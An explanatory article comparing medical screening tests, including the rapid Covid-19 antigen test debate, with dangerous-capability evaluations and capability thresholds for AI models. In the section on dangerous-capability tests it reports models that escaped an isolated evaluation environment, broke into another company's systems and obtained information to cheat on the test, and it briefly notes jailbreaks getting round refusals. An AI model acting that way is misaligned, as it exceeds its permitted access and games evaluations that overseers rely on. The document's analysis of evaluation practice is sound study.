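# Screening AI models for hazardous capabilities with tests set to a danger threshold

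## What a screening test does, and what is screened for in an AI model

Screening means testing large numbers of people who seem well, to find the few who probably have a disease while treatment can still help them. Since about 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have run comparable tests on new models, checking for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They promise stronger safeguards if a model does too well. In both fields, the test's designer has to choose whether a positive result means any trace of the condition or only a dangerous level of it. The second design is the natural one for AI models, since nearly any model can answer some questions about biology, but nobody can say exactly where the dangerous level lies.

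### Screening and its errors

*Screening programmes* (2020), a guide from the European office of the World Health Organization (WHO), compares screening to a sieve that separates people who probably have a condition from people who probably do not. The result is never certain. Diagnosis starts with a person who has symptoms, or whom there is some other reason to suspect is ill, and tries to determine what is wrong. Wilson and Jungner made this distinction in a 1968 WHO publication that still shapes the field, writing that a screening test is not diagnostic and that anyone with a positive or suspicious finding must be referred to a physician. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, explains that screening tests are useful because they cost less, take less time and are less intrusive for the patient than diagnostic tests. They also produce more errors than diagnostic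 tests do.

*STARD 2015*, a checklist for studies of test accuracy (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines the target condition as the disease or condition that the test should detect. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether that condition is present, and researchers judge a cheaper test against it. Older papers call it a "gold standard", but as Trevethan notes, many of these standards are themselves doubtful in some respects, and "reference standard" has become more common.

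Choosing the target condition can be difficult. Some of the cancers that breast cancer screening finds would never have harmed the woman who has them. WHO quotes an estimate for the United Kingdom: for every 1,000 women aged 50 to 70 invited for screening every three years, the programme saves 4 from dying of breast cancer and finds 13 cancers that would have done no harm. Doctors can't tell which women are in which group, so they offer treatment to all of them. Finer imaging and more sensitive biomarkers make this problem worse, because they pick up smaller and often more benign instances of the disease. "Has cancer" and "has a cancer that will do harm" are therefore different target conditions, and a laboratory can check only the first at the time of the test.

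A related measure, the limit of detection, is the smallest amount of a substance that a test reliably finds. Laboratories establish it with samples of known concentration. In *Multidisciplinary assessment of the Abbott BinaxNOW SARS-CoV-2 point-of-care antigen test*, for instance, researchers diluted live virus step by step and set the limit at the lowest concentration that a rapid Covid-19 test detected 95% of the time. Some writers call this "analytical sensitivity", and *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics* attributes much confusion to such overlapping names. Sensitivity in the ordinary sense concerns people rather than amounts of a substance. A test with an excellent limit of detection will still miss an infected patient if the swab doesn't pick up the virus.

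Sensitivity is the share of people with the target condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Both are calculated for people whose true state is already known from the reference standard. A patient who knows only her test result needs a predictive value, which is the chance that the result is right. The positive predictive value applies to a positive result and the negative predictive value to a negative one.

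Suppose a programme tests 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the condition, with a test of 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Of the 100 people who have the condition, 90 test positive and 10 test negative. Of the 9,900 who do not, 495 (5%) test positive. Only 90 of the 585 positive results are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 15%. Of the 9,415 negative results, 9,405 (99.9%) are correct. This percentage makes the test look a little better than it is, because 99% of the people tested did not have the condition in the first place. A negative result lowers a person's risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940.

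A test with 90% sensitivity is not necessarily right about 90% of its positives, though many readers expect it to be. Trevethan attributes this mistake to what logicians call confusion of the inverse. For example, a dog is likely to have four legs, but that doesn't make a four-legged animal likely to be a dog. The share of positives that are correct depends on how common the condition is. If 10% of the 10,000 people had it, the same test would produce 900 true positives and 450 false ones, so two positives in three would be correct. *Type 1 diabetes risk factors, risk prediction and presymptomatic detection* describes a much rarer disease, affecting 3 people in 1,000, for which false positives outnumber true ones.

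Most tests produce a number, and somebody has to choose the cut-off at which it counts as positive. The scores of healthy and ill people overlap, so no cut-off separates the two groups completely, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table below uses the same 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the condition. The middle row shows the test just described, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures for a lower and a higher cut-off on the same test.

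| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | Cases missed | False positives | Share of positives that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 98% | 85% | 98 | 2 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Higher | 70% | 99% | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41% |

According to WHO, some programmes deliberately choose the low cut-off and then give everyone who tests positive a second, highly specific test. If the second test had a specificity of 99%, and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would wrongly flag only about 15 of the 1,485 healthy people. Whether this approach is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The diabetes paper recommends high sensitivity for severe, highly contagious diseases that need immediate action, and high certainty where treatment can wait or has serious side effects.

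The literature disagrees somewhat on how far sensitivity and specificity are properties of the test itself. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as generally stable for a given test, with only the predictive values changing with how common the disease is. Bossuyt and colleagues consider it well established that both vary with the kind of patient, the tests the patient has already had, and the definition of the reference standard. The second view is safer to work with when applying a test to a new population.

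### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Evaluators separately study whether the model behaves as its developer intended, which they call alignment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the difference with an obedient model that is dangerous because it helps a malicious user. The two problems can also occur together. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its own cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

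Developers run these evaluations in-house and usually publish some of the results in a "system card" when they release a model. Government institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute, run them too, as do outside evaluators, most of them small and specialised. Two nonprofits are among the outside evaluators: METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which is prominent in the field, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Outside evaluators work largely on terms that the companies set. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to examine the model Astra before its release, but SecureBio got only four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 business days or more are often necessary.

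METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve AI companies as they stood in December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company considers stronger safeguards necessary. The dangers the policies cover most often are help with biological weapons (often together with chemical ones), cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress in everything else. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to set measurable risk tiers.

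A threshold determines when a developer must have safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop this idea the year before, stated the rule in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to ensure that even a determined user could not get that help from it, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

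Both safeguards are hard to provide. When Karnofsky wrote, users could still get around a model's refusals with patterns of dialogue called "jailbreaks", and anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that produces the refusals. Requiring both safeguards for models that pose no such risk would be wasteful, so it is important to have a test that can identify the models that do. Karnofsky also saw a political advantage in tying the safeguards to a test. People who expect dangerous models soon can sign the same commitment as people who think they will never arrive, because the second group expects little expense beyond the testing.

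The Carnegie Endowment describes an ideal experiment in which researchers would recruit capable people without relevant expertise, give them basic equipment, a moderate budget and access to the model, and instruct them to produce and release a particular weapon. A control group would try the same thing without the model. The results would show how often the group with the model succeeded and how much of that success was due to the model. Evaluators call the model's contribution uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it.

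Nobody can run that experiment, but evaluators can approximate it by giving volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps in making a weapon, with a harmless organism in place of the dangerous one. Such studies are slow and expensive, and their results depend heavily on the step they examine. CSIS cites one in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet, though a written protocol may still fail in the laboratory. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. The primer adds that uplift also varies with the person. A model that supplies one missing piece of knowledge may give a well-equipped laboratory most of what it still needs but barely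 help a novice.

When Karnofsky (2024) wrote *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, most evaluations were fairly simple. An evaluator might ask a model questions about chemistry or biology and compare its answers with those of people working without one. The reasoning is that answering these questions is strictly easier than advising on a weapon, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be able to give that advice. This is close to the logic of medical screening, where a cheap test comes first and negative results provide most of the reassurance. Karnofsky also proposed a counterpart to medicine's expensive confirmatory test, which he called a "limit eval". This is the hardest relevant evaluation that anyone could run in principle, such as having the model guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as producing the weapon. It is reasonable to aim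 for cheap tests on which failure is strong evidence that the model would also fail the limit eval. To confirm that they meet this aim, somebody would have to run both kinds of test on the same models, as medical researchers do when they compare a screening test with its reference standard.

A model's score also depends on the skill of the people testing it. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test by prompting it, giving it tools or training it further. A model that seems incapable under one prompt may succeed under another, much as a carelessly taken swab from an infected patient can come back negative. Seven of the twelve policies that METR compared contain a commitment on elicitation.

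Wilson and Jungner listed ten principles for deciding whether to screen for a disease. One is that there should be an agreed policy on whom to treat as patients, and the if-then rule is an attempt to supply such a policy for AI models. Another is that doctors should adequately understand how the condition develops from its latent to its declared stage. This principle is harder to meet for AI models. Medical researchers can follow patients over the years and check a screening test against a biopsy or a better assay. Evaluators of AI models have a few dozen models, hardly any of them alike, and no record of one passing from harmless to catastrophic. They cannot calculate a test's sensitivity without a reference standard, or its predictive value without also knowing how common dangerous models are. This leaves open what a screening test can achieve when its target is a level of danger that no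 one has observed.

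## Testing for infectiousness instead of infection: the case of rapid Covid-19 tests

During the Covid-19 pandemic, a group of researchers proposed screening whole populations for dangerous amounts of virus with cheap tests that miss smaller amounts. Critics replied that nobody knew how much virus was dangerous. Evaluators of AI models face a worse version of this problem, and they can learn from the Covid-19 dispute because researchers later checked some of the claims against measurements.

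The standard laboratory test for the virus is PCR, which doubles any viral genetic material (RNA) in a sample 30 to 40 times, so it can detect a tiny trace. A rapid antigen test (also called a lateral flow test) is a strip that reacts to viral protein. It is cheap, needs no laboratory and gives a result within about half an hour, but it turns positive only when the sample contains much more virus.

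In the *New England Journal of Medicine* article *Rethinking Covid-19 Test Sensitivity*, Mina, Parker and Larremore (2020) criticised the US Food and Drug Administration and most scientists for judging tests almost entirely by how well they detected molecules in a single sample. They argued that broad screening should be judged by how many infections a programme detects when it uses the same test repeatedly. A mediocre test that people take often can therefore detect more infections than an excellent one that they take rarely.

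### The case for a less sensitive test

The argument starts from the claim that people infect others mainly when they carry a lot of virus. *Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 screening* (Larremore, Wilder, Mina, Parker and colleagues, 2021) gives the evidence. PCR can detect as few as about 1,000 copies of viral RNA per millilitre, and rapid tests about 100,000. Laboratories had found little or no infectious virus in samples with fewer than 1,000,000 copies, partly because PCR also picks up stray RNA and defective particles that cannot infect anyone. If people become infectious at about a million copies, both kinds of test can detect everyone who is infectious, and the rapid test has a tenfold margin.

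Viral load also grows exponentially, so a test that is 100 times less sensitive turns positive only a little later. Larremore and colleagues put the delay at about a day, but they had to base this figure on influenza and on experiments in ferrets. *Viral dynamics of acute SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Kissler, Fauver and colleagues, 2021) measured the growth in people. When the National Basketball Association resumed its season in 2020, players, staff and vendors took PCR tests, most of them no more than a day apart. In the 46 people with new infections, viral load rose by an average of 1.5 powers of ten a day, or about thirtyfold. At that rate a hundredfold increase takes 32 hours, with an uncertainty range of 24 to 40, which is slightly longer than Larremore and colleagues estimated.

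The viral load falls much more slowly than it rises, by a factor of about four a day, so it takes more than three days to drop from 100,000 copies to 1,000. In a typical infection, PCR would be positive and a rapid test negative on nearly five days, most of them after the peak, when the person is unlikely to infect anyone. Some people still carry traces of RNA weeks later. Mina complained in Harvard Magazine's *New Test Paradigm Needed for SARS-CoV-2* that most people took a sensitive test long after they had stopped transmitting the virus. Isolating them then does nothing to contain an epidemic.

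The last part of the argument concerns speed and repetition, and the growth rate that Kissler and colleagues measured makes it possible to put rough numbers on it. Suppose again that people become infectious at a million copies. The load takes 48 hours to rise to that level from PCR's limit of detection, and 16 hours from the rapid test's. A programme uses up some of this time waiting for the next test, on average half the retest interval (the time between one test and the next). It uses up more waiting for the result. The average warning is what remains:

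warning = time from detectable to infectious − half the retest interval − wait for the result

| Test | Retest interval | Wait for result | Average timing of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR | 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours before the person is infectious |
| PCR | 1 day | 2 days | 12 hours after |
| PCR | 7 days | 1 day | 60 hours after |
| Rapid | 1 day | none | 4 hours before |
| Rapid | 3 days | none | 20 hours after |

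Daily PCR with next-day results would do slightly better than a daily rapid test. But PCR was expensive and laboratories often took one or two days to return a result, so the realistic choice in 2020 was between occasional PCR and frequent rapid tests. A rapid test every three days produces a result 40 hours sooner than weekly PCR, even though PCR could have detected the infection earlier.

### Simulated epidemics

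Larremore and colleagues tested the argument in a simulation of 10,000 infected people whose viral loads rose and fell at different speeds. They assumed that nobody was infectious below a million copies and that, above that level, infectiousness increased with the logarithm of the load. They also assumed that 35% of people would develop symptoms and isolate within three days of their peak, while the rest would carry on as normal unless they tested positive.

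Depending on which of the two tests was used, weekly testing removed 62% to 66% of total infectiousness and fortnightly testing removed 45% to 47%. Halving the interval therefore removed at least 17 percentage points more, while a hundredfold improvement in the limit of detection removed at most four more. The researchers then simulated epidemics in a population of 20,000, about the size of a large university, and in a city modelled on New York. Weekly testing with either test held infections down, but fortnightly testing did not bring them under control.

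Slow results undid much of this benefit. In one example, a person takes a test two days after their viral load peaks, when 35% of their total infectiousness has already passed. Isolating after an immediate result prevents the other 65%. If the result takes two days, a further 34% passes while the person waits, and isolation prevents only 31%. Kissler and colleagues describe the same loss using "effective sensitivity", the chance that a test taken today identifies someone who will be infectious at an event some days later. A result that was correct three days before a party may not show whether someone is infectious at the party.

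Paltiel, Zheng and Walensky (2020), in *Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening*, asked when a better test is worth having. They simulated an 80-day term at a college with 5,000 students, 10 of them infected at the start. Without intervention, each infected student would infect 2.5 others on average. Another 10 students caught the virus off campus every week. The table gives total infections by the end of term.

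| Students tested | With a test of 70% sensitivity | With a test of 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 162 | 149 |
| Every 2 days | 243 | 202 |
| Every 3 days | 379 | 280 |
| Weekly | 1,840 | 1,118 |

The test with 90% sensitivity prevented 13 more infections than the one with 70% sensitivity when students were tested daily, and 722 more when they were tested weekly, because a missed case went on spreading the virus for another week instead of another day. The claim that sensitivity is secondary therefore holds only where testing is frequent. The less sensitive test was still better value when used more often. Paltiel and colleagues assumed that it cost $10 and the more sensitive one $50. Using the cheaper test every two days cost $2.3 million and left 243 students infected, while using the more expensive one weekly cost $2.8 million and left 1,118 infected.

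How often students need testing depends on how quickly the virus spreads. When each infected student passed the virus to 3.5 others and more infections arrived from outside, weekly testing failed with every test. Even at 90% sensitivity, 4,951 of the 5,000 students caught the virus. Daily testing with the 70%-sensitive test kept the total to 481.

Frequent testing also produces more false positives. At 98% specificity, a daily test of 5,000 mostly healthy students wrongly flags about 100 a day. In the simulation, an average of 116 students occupied the isolation dormitory, and only 21 of them were infected. Raising specificity to 99.7% cut the average number of healthy students there from 95 to 15. Paltiel and colleagues concluded that specificity would matter far more than sensitivity. The American Society for Microbiology's *SARS-CoV-2 Testing*, a reply to Mina's group, raised the same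 concern and added that nobody had real-world data to support the strategy. Mina later told American Scientist that one widely used rapid test produced about one false positive in 1,500.

In Paltiel's simulation, an infected student has the same chance of being detected at every test, whatever the earlier results. On that assumption, a test that detects 70% of infections would miss an infected person three times in a row in only about 3% of cases. If something about the person causes the miss, such as virus multiplying in the throat when the swab goes into the nose, the second and third tests are much less likely to detect the infection.

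### The objection: nobody had located the dangerous level

By December 2020 the British government was distributing rapid tests made by Innova to care homes, universities, health workers and schools. *Lateral flow tests cannot rule out SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a *BMJ* editorial by Deeks and Raffle that month, objected that politicians and scientists were wrongly treating "high viral load" as if it meant "infectious". Laboratories had grown live virus from some people with low loads. The measured load also depends on how much material the swab collects, and nobody knew whether people could spread virus that a laboratory failed to grow.

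Deeks and Raffle pointed out that the simulation by Larremore and colleagues already contains the disputed assumption. The simulated rapid test turns positive at 100,000 copies and nobody is infectious below a million, so a person who tests negative cannot be infectious at that moment. Larremore and colleagues had varied how infectiousness depends on viral load, and their results held when it rose in direct proportion to viral load and when it was the same for everyone above a million copies. Those checks don't show how reliably a test finds a high viral load outside the laboratory.

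The British figures on that question were discouraging. Laboratory scientists using the Innova test found 79% of infections, and research nurses found 73%. Employees of ordinary test centres, who followed written instructions, found only 58%. Government announcements quoted 76.8%, which pooled the two expert groups and left out the test-centre staff, even though the staff worked in the conditions closest to mass testing. Most of the people in these studies had symptoms. In Liverpool, where most of the people tested had no symptoms, the test found about half of the cases that PCR found, and just over 70% of those with higher viral loads.

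If a test misses half of infections, a negative result only halves a person's chance of being infected. How much this matters depends on what people do next. If they keep taking every other precaution, the programme helps by finding cases that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The British government also wanted to act on negative results. Its prime minister had told Parliament that the tests would let people who were not infectious "continue as normal". Deeks and Raffle feared that infected people with negative results would carry the virus into hospitals and care homes. Innova itself warned in its instructions against basing infection-control decisions on a negative result alone. According to CLP Magazine, the microbiologists Arnaout and Kirby had a similar worry about less sensitive tests in general, which is that some, though not all, of the people they miss will infect others.

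### The reply: PCR is the wrong reference standard

*Clarifying the evidence on SARS-CoV-2 antigen rapid tests in public health responses* (Mina, Peto and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2021) replied that critics were judging the test against the wrong target condition. Most infected people are contagious for 4 to 8 days, but PCR stays positive for a median of 22 to 33 days. People are probably no longer infectious for half to three-quarters of the time they test positive by PCR. A perfect test of infectiousness would therefore detect only 30% to 40% of PCR-positive people without symptoms in a steady outbreak. The share rises to 50% or 60% when infections are surging, because more of them are recent, and falls to 30% or less when the outbreak is shrinking.

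Liverpool's outbreak was shrinking during the pilot, so the rapid test was likely to miss many PCR-positive cases. If these percentages are right, the half it did find is more than a test that detected only infectious people would have found, so some of the people it flagged must have already stopped being infectious.

The same paper discusses a more extreme result from the University of Birmingham, where 7,189 students took the Innova test and two were positive. Researchers used PCR to retest 710 of the students who had tested negative and found six infections. From these, they estimated that the test had missed 60 infections in the whole group and had a sensitivity of 3%. All six students had very low viral loads, around 1,000 copies or fewer, at which a rapid test should be negative. Mina and colleagues concluded that the test was working as expected.

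Their argument shows why PCR could not settle the dispute. A good test of infectiousness will score badly against PCR, but so will a poor test of infection that misses cases at random. Telling the two apart requires looking at the people most likely to be infectious. In Liverpool the rapid test detected 19 of the 24 samples with the most virus (79%), including 10 of the 11 with the very highest loads. These rates are better than one half, but the test still missed five people with a great deal of virus in their samples. With so few samples, the true rate for the group of 24 could be anywhere from about 60% to 91%.

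Even the definition of a high viral load was uncertain. PCR laboratories report how many rounds of doubling a sample needs before the virus becomes detectable, and fewer rounds mean more virus. Mina and colleagues estimated that 18 to 21 rounds in the Liverpool laboratory corresponded to between 100,000 and a million copies, the range below which virus usually stops growing in culture. Other laboratories put this point at 30 rounds. A difference of ten rounds normally means a thousandfold difference in virus, and there was no international standard for converting between laboratories' scales. Three of the paper's five authors had government grants to evaluate the Liverpool pilot, which is a reason for some caution about their interpretation of it, but doesn't affect the point about PCR.

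### What live virus showed

Viral culture is a better reference standard for infectiousness than PCR. A laboratory puts the sample on living cells and waits to see whether virus infects them. Culture is too slow and laborious for routine testing.

*Longitudinal assessment of diagnostic test performance* (Smith, Gibson and colleagues, 2021) followed 43 infected adults who took daily samples for up to two weeks. According to a review of the study at Johns Hopkins, PCR picked up infections earlier in the infectious period than the rapid test did. But when used every three days, both tests reached a sensitivity of 80% to 85%, which supports the case for repeated testing.

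In Britain, researchers deliberately infected healthy young volunteers and tracked the virus from the beginning. Imperial College London's *COVID-19 human challenge study reveals detailed insights into infection* reports their estimate that rapid tests twice a week would diagnose an infection before the person had produced 70% to 80% of their live virus. The tests worked less well when virus levels were low, at the very start and end of infection, and could miss early infectious virus, particularly if people swabbed only the nose.

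*Onset and window of SARS-CoV-2 infectiousness and temporal correlation with symptom onset* (Hakki, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on natural infections. The researchers recruited 738 recent contacts of Covid-19 cases, asked them to take daily swabs, and detected 57 infections while the virus was still multiplying. They measured the amount of live virus in each sample and tried the Innova test on the same material. *SARS-CoV-2 Viral Shedding and Rapid Antigen Test Performance* (Smith-Jeffcoat, Mellis and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison among 236 infected people in the United States in 2022 and 2023, when most of the population had some immunity. For each reference standard, the table shows the share of positive samples that the rapid test detected.

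| Samples | Against PCR | Against viral culture |
|---|---|---|
| Hakki and colleagues, all | 47% | 79% |
| Up to the peak of viral load | 47% | 67% |
| After the peak | 47% | 92% |
| Smith-Jeffcoat and colleagues, all | 47% | 80% |
| Days with fever | 77% | 94% |
| Days with any symptom | 56% | 85% |
| Days without symptoms | 18% | 45% |

Both teams found that a rapid test detects live virus much more reliably than it detects RNA. Mina's side was right on this point, and the headline figure of one half was a misleading measure of a test for infectiousness. *Duration of viral infectiousness and correlation with symptoms and diagnostic testing*, a study of adults who were ill at home, is consistent with this finding. Its discussion ranks antigen results above both PCR and symptoms as a predictor of live virus.

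The rows for early infection and for days without symptoms give the proposal weaker support, and those are the times when a screening programme needs to find people. The rapid test missed a third of the samples with live virus before the peak, and more than half on symptom-free days. The comparison with PCR did not show the weakness before the peak, because it put sensitivity at 47% both before and after. Hakki and colleagues note that earlier studies overestimated sensitivity against culture, at 93% to 98%, because they did not record when in the infection each sample was taken. They advised against using the test for early diagnosis unless people used it daily. Daily use caught many of the cases missed at first. Of 29 people who tested negative while shedding live virus, 17 tested positive the next day.

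Hakki and colleagues also found that the ratio of RNA to live virus rises during an infection. Ten days after a person's first positive PCR, it took nearly 100 times as much RNA to yield one infectious virus as it had at the start. The dangerous level of RNA, which Deeks and Raffle had rightly said was uncertain, therefore also changes over the course of an infection. If a million copies were the right threshold late in an infection, the equivalent early on might be nearer 10,000, which a rapid test would miss.

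Culture is an imperfect reference standard too, because whether one person infects another depends partly on their behaviour, how close they are and how much virus gets into the air. Hakki and colleagues therefore wrote that no reference standard for infectiousness exists, and described their results as a window of potential infectiousness. Estimates of this window differ. Hakki and colleagues found live virus for a median of 5 days, whereas the study of adults ill at home put the average end of infectiousness at 11 days after symptoms began.

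There was still little evidence on whether mass rapid testing reduced transmission. Cochrane's *How accurate are rapid antigen tests for diagnosing COVID-19?*, which covers research up to March 2021, called for more. Høeg and Prasad (2023), in *Rapid antigen testing for COVID-19*, argued that high-quality evidence of benefit was still missing and that false reassurance might even increase transmission. They also cited sensitivities below 30%, and close to zero in the first 48 hours of infection. These figures use PCR as the standard, so the objection of Mina and colleagues applies to them, and a test with a higher limit of detection than PCR should be negative in the first day or two. The missing evidence of benefit is the more serious criticism, because a better reference standard would not answer it.

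By 2024 the purpose of testing had changed as well. Doctors had antiviral drugs that patients need to start within five to seven days of their first symptoms, and public health agencies cared more about preventing severe illness than about stopping every transmission. For high-risk patients, infection was once again the right target condition. Smith-Jeffcoat and colleagues, writing for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, recommended PCR for these patients and advised people to use rapid tests only after symptoms appeared.

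### When the design works

A test with its cut-off set near the dangerous level needs a marker that rises with the danger, especially in the early stage when there is still time to act. Viral load tracks infectiousness imperfectly. A designer can allow for some mismatch by lowering the cut-off, which causes more false alarms, but has to know roughly how large the mismatch is. Nobody knew this for Covid-19 until researchers had followed people from the first days of infection.

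That knowledge depends on a reference standard that someone can check, at least in a small group. Viral culture was slow and measured only part of what makes a person infectious, but it could have proved either side of the dispute wrong. The check also has to cover the stage of infection and the kind of people that the programme will screen, because a test that finds 94% of live virus in people with fever may find fewer than half of the cases among people who feel well.

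To catch every case before it becomes dangerous, the retest interval plus the wait for a result must be shorter than the time between a case becoming detectable and becoming dangerous. Under the million-copy assumption, the rapid test allows 16 hours, so even daily testing with instant results lets some people become infectious before they are detected. A programme can accept this if harm accumulates gradually and catching a case on its first infectious day still prevents most of it. If a single undetected day could do all the damage, the alarm threshold must be low enough to meet the timing condition. Retesting also helps only to the extent that a second test can detect what the first one missed.

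People then have to act on the results. Larremore and colleagues assumed that everyone who tested positive would isolate, and Paltiel and colleagues allowed eight hours for finding and moving each student. The response must also be tolerable when the result is wrong. In the simulated college, a confirmatory test released healthy students after a day. Without it, false positives would have filled the isolation dormitory. A negative result covers only the hours until the next test is due. A care-home visitor who tests negative on Monday may be infectious by Friday, so the result doesn't justify going without a mask all week.

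## What a capability threshold is, and the ways it can be undefined

People who write about AI models use the word "threshold" for three things that are easy to confuse: an acceptable level of risk, a level of capability, and a score on a test. The dispute over rapid Covid-19 tests involved the same three kinds of quantity. A college had to decide how many infections it would tolerate, researchers had to estimate how much virus makes a person infectious, and the manufacturer had to choose how much viral protein turns the strip positive. Strictly, a capability threshold is the level of capability, and the test result that triggers action is the alarm score. A developer can be precise about one of the three and vague about the others.

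### Risk, capability and score

A level of acceptable risk must specify both the size of a harm to the world and its probability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy by which the company decides what safeguards its models need, covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition gives the size of the harm but no probability. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and decides for itself what is sufficient.

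To get from an acceptable risk to a capability threshold, someone has to estimate how many people would try to cause the harm and how much the model would improve their chances. When the probabilities are small, the relation is roughly:

added risk per year = serious attempts per year × added chance of success per attempt

Suppose a government will tolerate a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that a model leads to a catastrophic attack, and that 20 groups a year would seriously attempt one with the model's help. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 20,000. The table shows how this limit changes with the tolerated risk and the number of groups. All the figures are invented.

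| Acceptable added risk per year | Limit per attempt with 20 attempts a year | Limit per attempt with 200 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

The strictest limit in the table is a hundred times lower than the most generous one, although the model is the same in every case. The limit also depends on society's defences. If companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders and stop nine in ten attempts that would otherwise succeed, the model can help each group ten times as much before it reaches the limit.

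Nobody could measure even the most generous of these limits directly. If a model adds 1 in 2,000 to the chance of success, researchers would have to watch 2,000 attempts to expect one extra success, and the laboratory trial that CSIS cites had 153 participants. Evaluators therefore give the model or its users easier tasks. From the scores, they infer what the model can do under test conditions, then estimate what a determined user could do with it, how much it would improve the chances of a real attack, and how much harm to expect. Someone then compares this harm with the level they are willing to accept. If any of these steps lacks support, so does the alarm score, however carefully evaluators measured it.

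Developers' policies focus on the middle of this chain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's policy, points out that the policy contains almost nothing about the evaluations themselves, so readers have to look for them in OpenAI's system cards.

### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels for each danger OpenAI tracks. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a model with Critical capability could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has separate thresholds for known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1), novel ones (CB-2), automated research, and AI systems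 in positions of trust from which they could commit sabotage. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives people with basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating them | CB-1: can "significantly help" people with, for example, a science degree to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them |
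| Novel biological or chemical weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat with no human intervention | CB-2: substitutes for the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Cyberattacks | High: automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | No threshold |
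| Automated AI research | High: is worth as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. Critical: is a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation |

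A model could cross one of the two similar thresholds for known weapons without crossing the other. OpenAI counts help with creating a weapon, while Anthropic counts help with both obtaining and deploying one. A model that could teach a novice to grow a pathogen but not to spread it would reach OpenAI's High level and might fall short of Anthropic's threshold.

OpenAI also sets a fixed baseline for this level, which is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without fixed dates, a developer could compare each new model with the previous one, and a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability even though no single model appeared to add much.

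Anthropic and OpenAI differ on how much acceleration from automated research they consider dangerous. If AI tripled the pace of progress, it could cross Anthropic's threshold, a doubling, while remaining below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition of Critical. In Anthropic's example of a doubling, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold improvement.

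Anthropic needed several attempts to reach this definition. In February 2026, its threshold referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers could take this to mean either that AI capabilities would improve twice as fast or that researchers would become twice as productive. Anthropic had meant the first, but the two readings could give different answers for the same model because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

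In July, Anthropic had to settle another case, in which AI tools make research much faster but other factors slow it down by as much, so the overall pace of progress stays constant. It decided that this would not count, because the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

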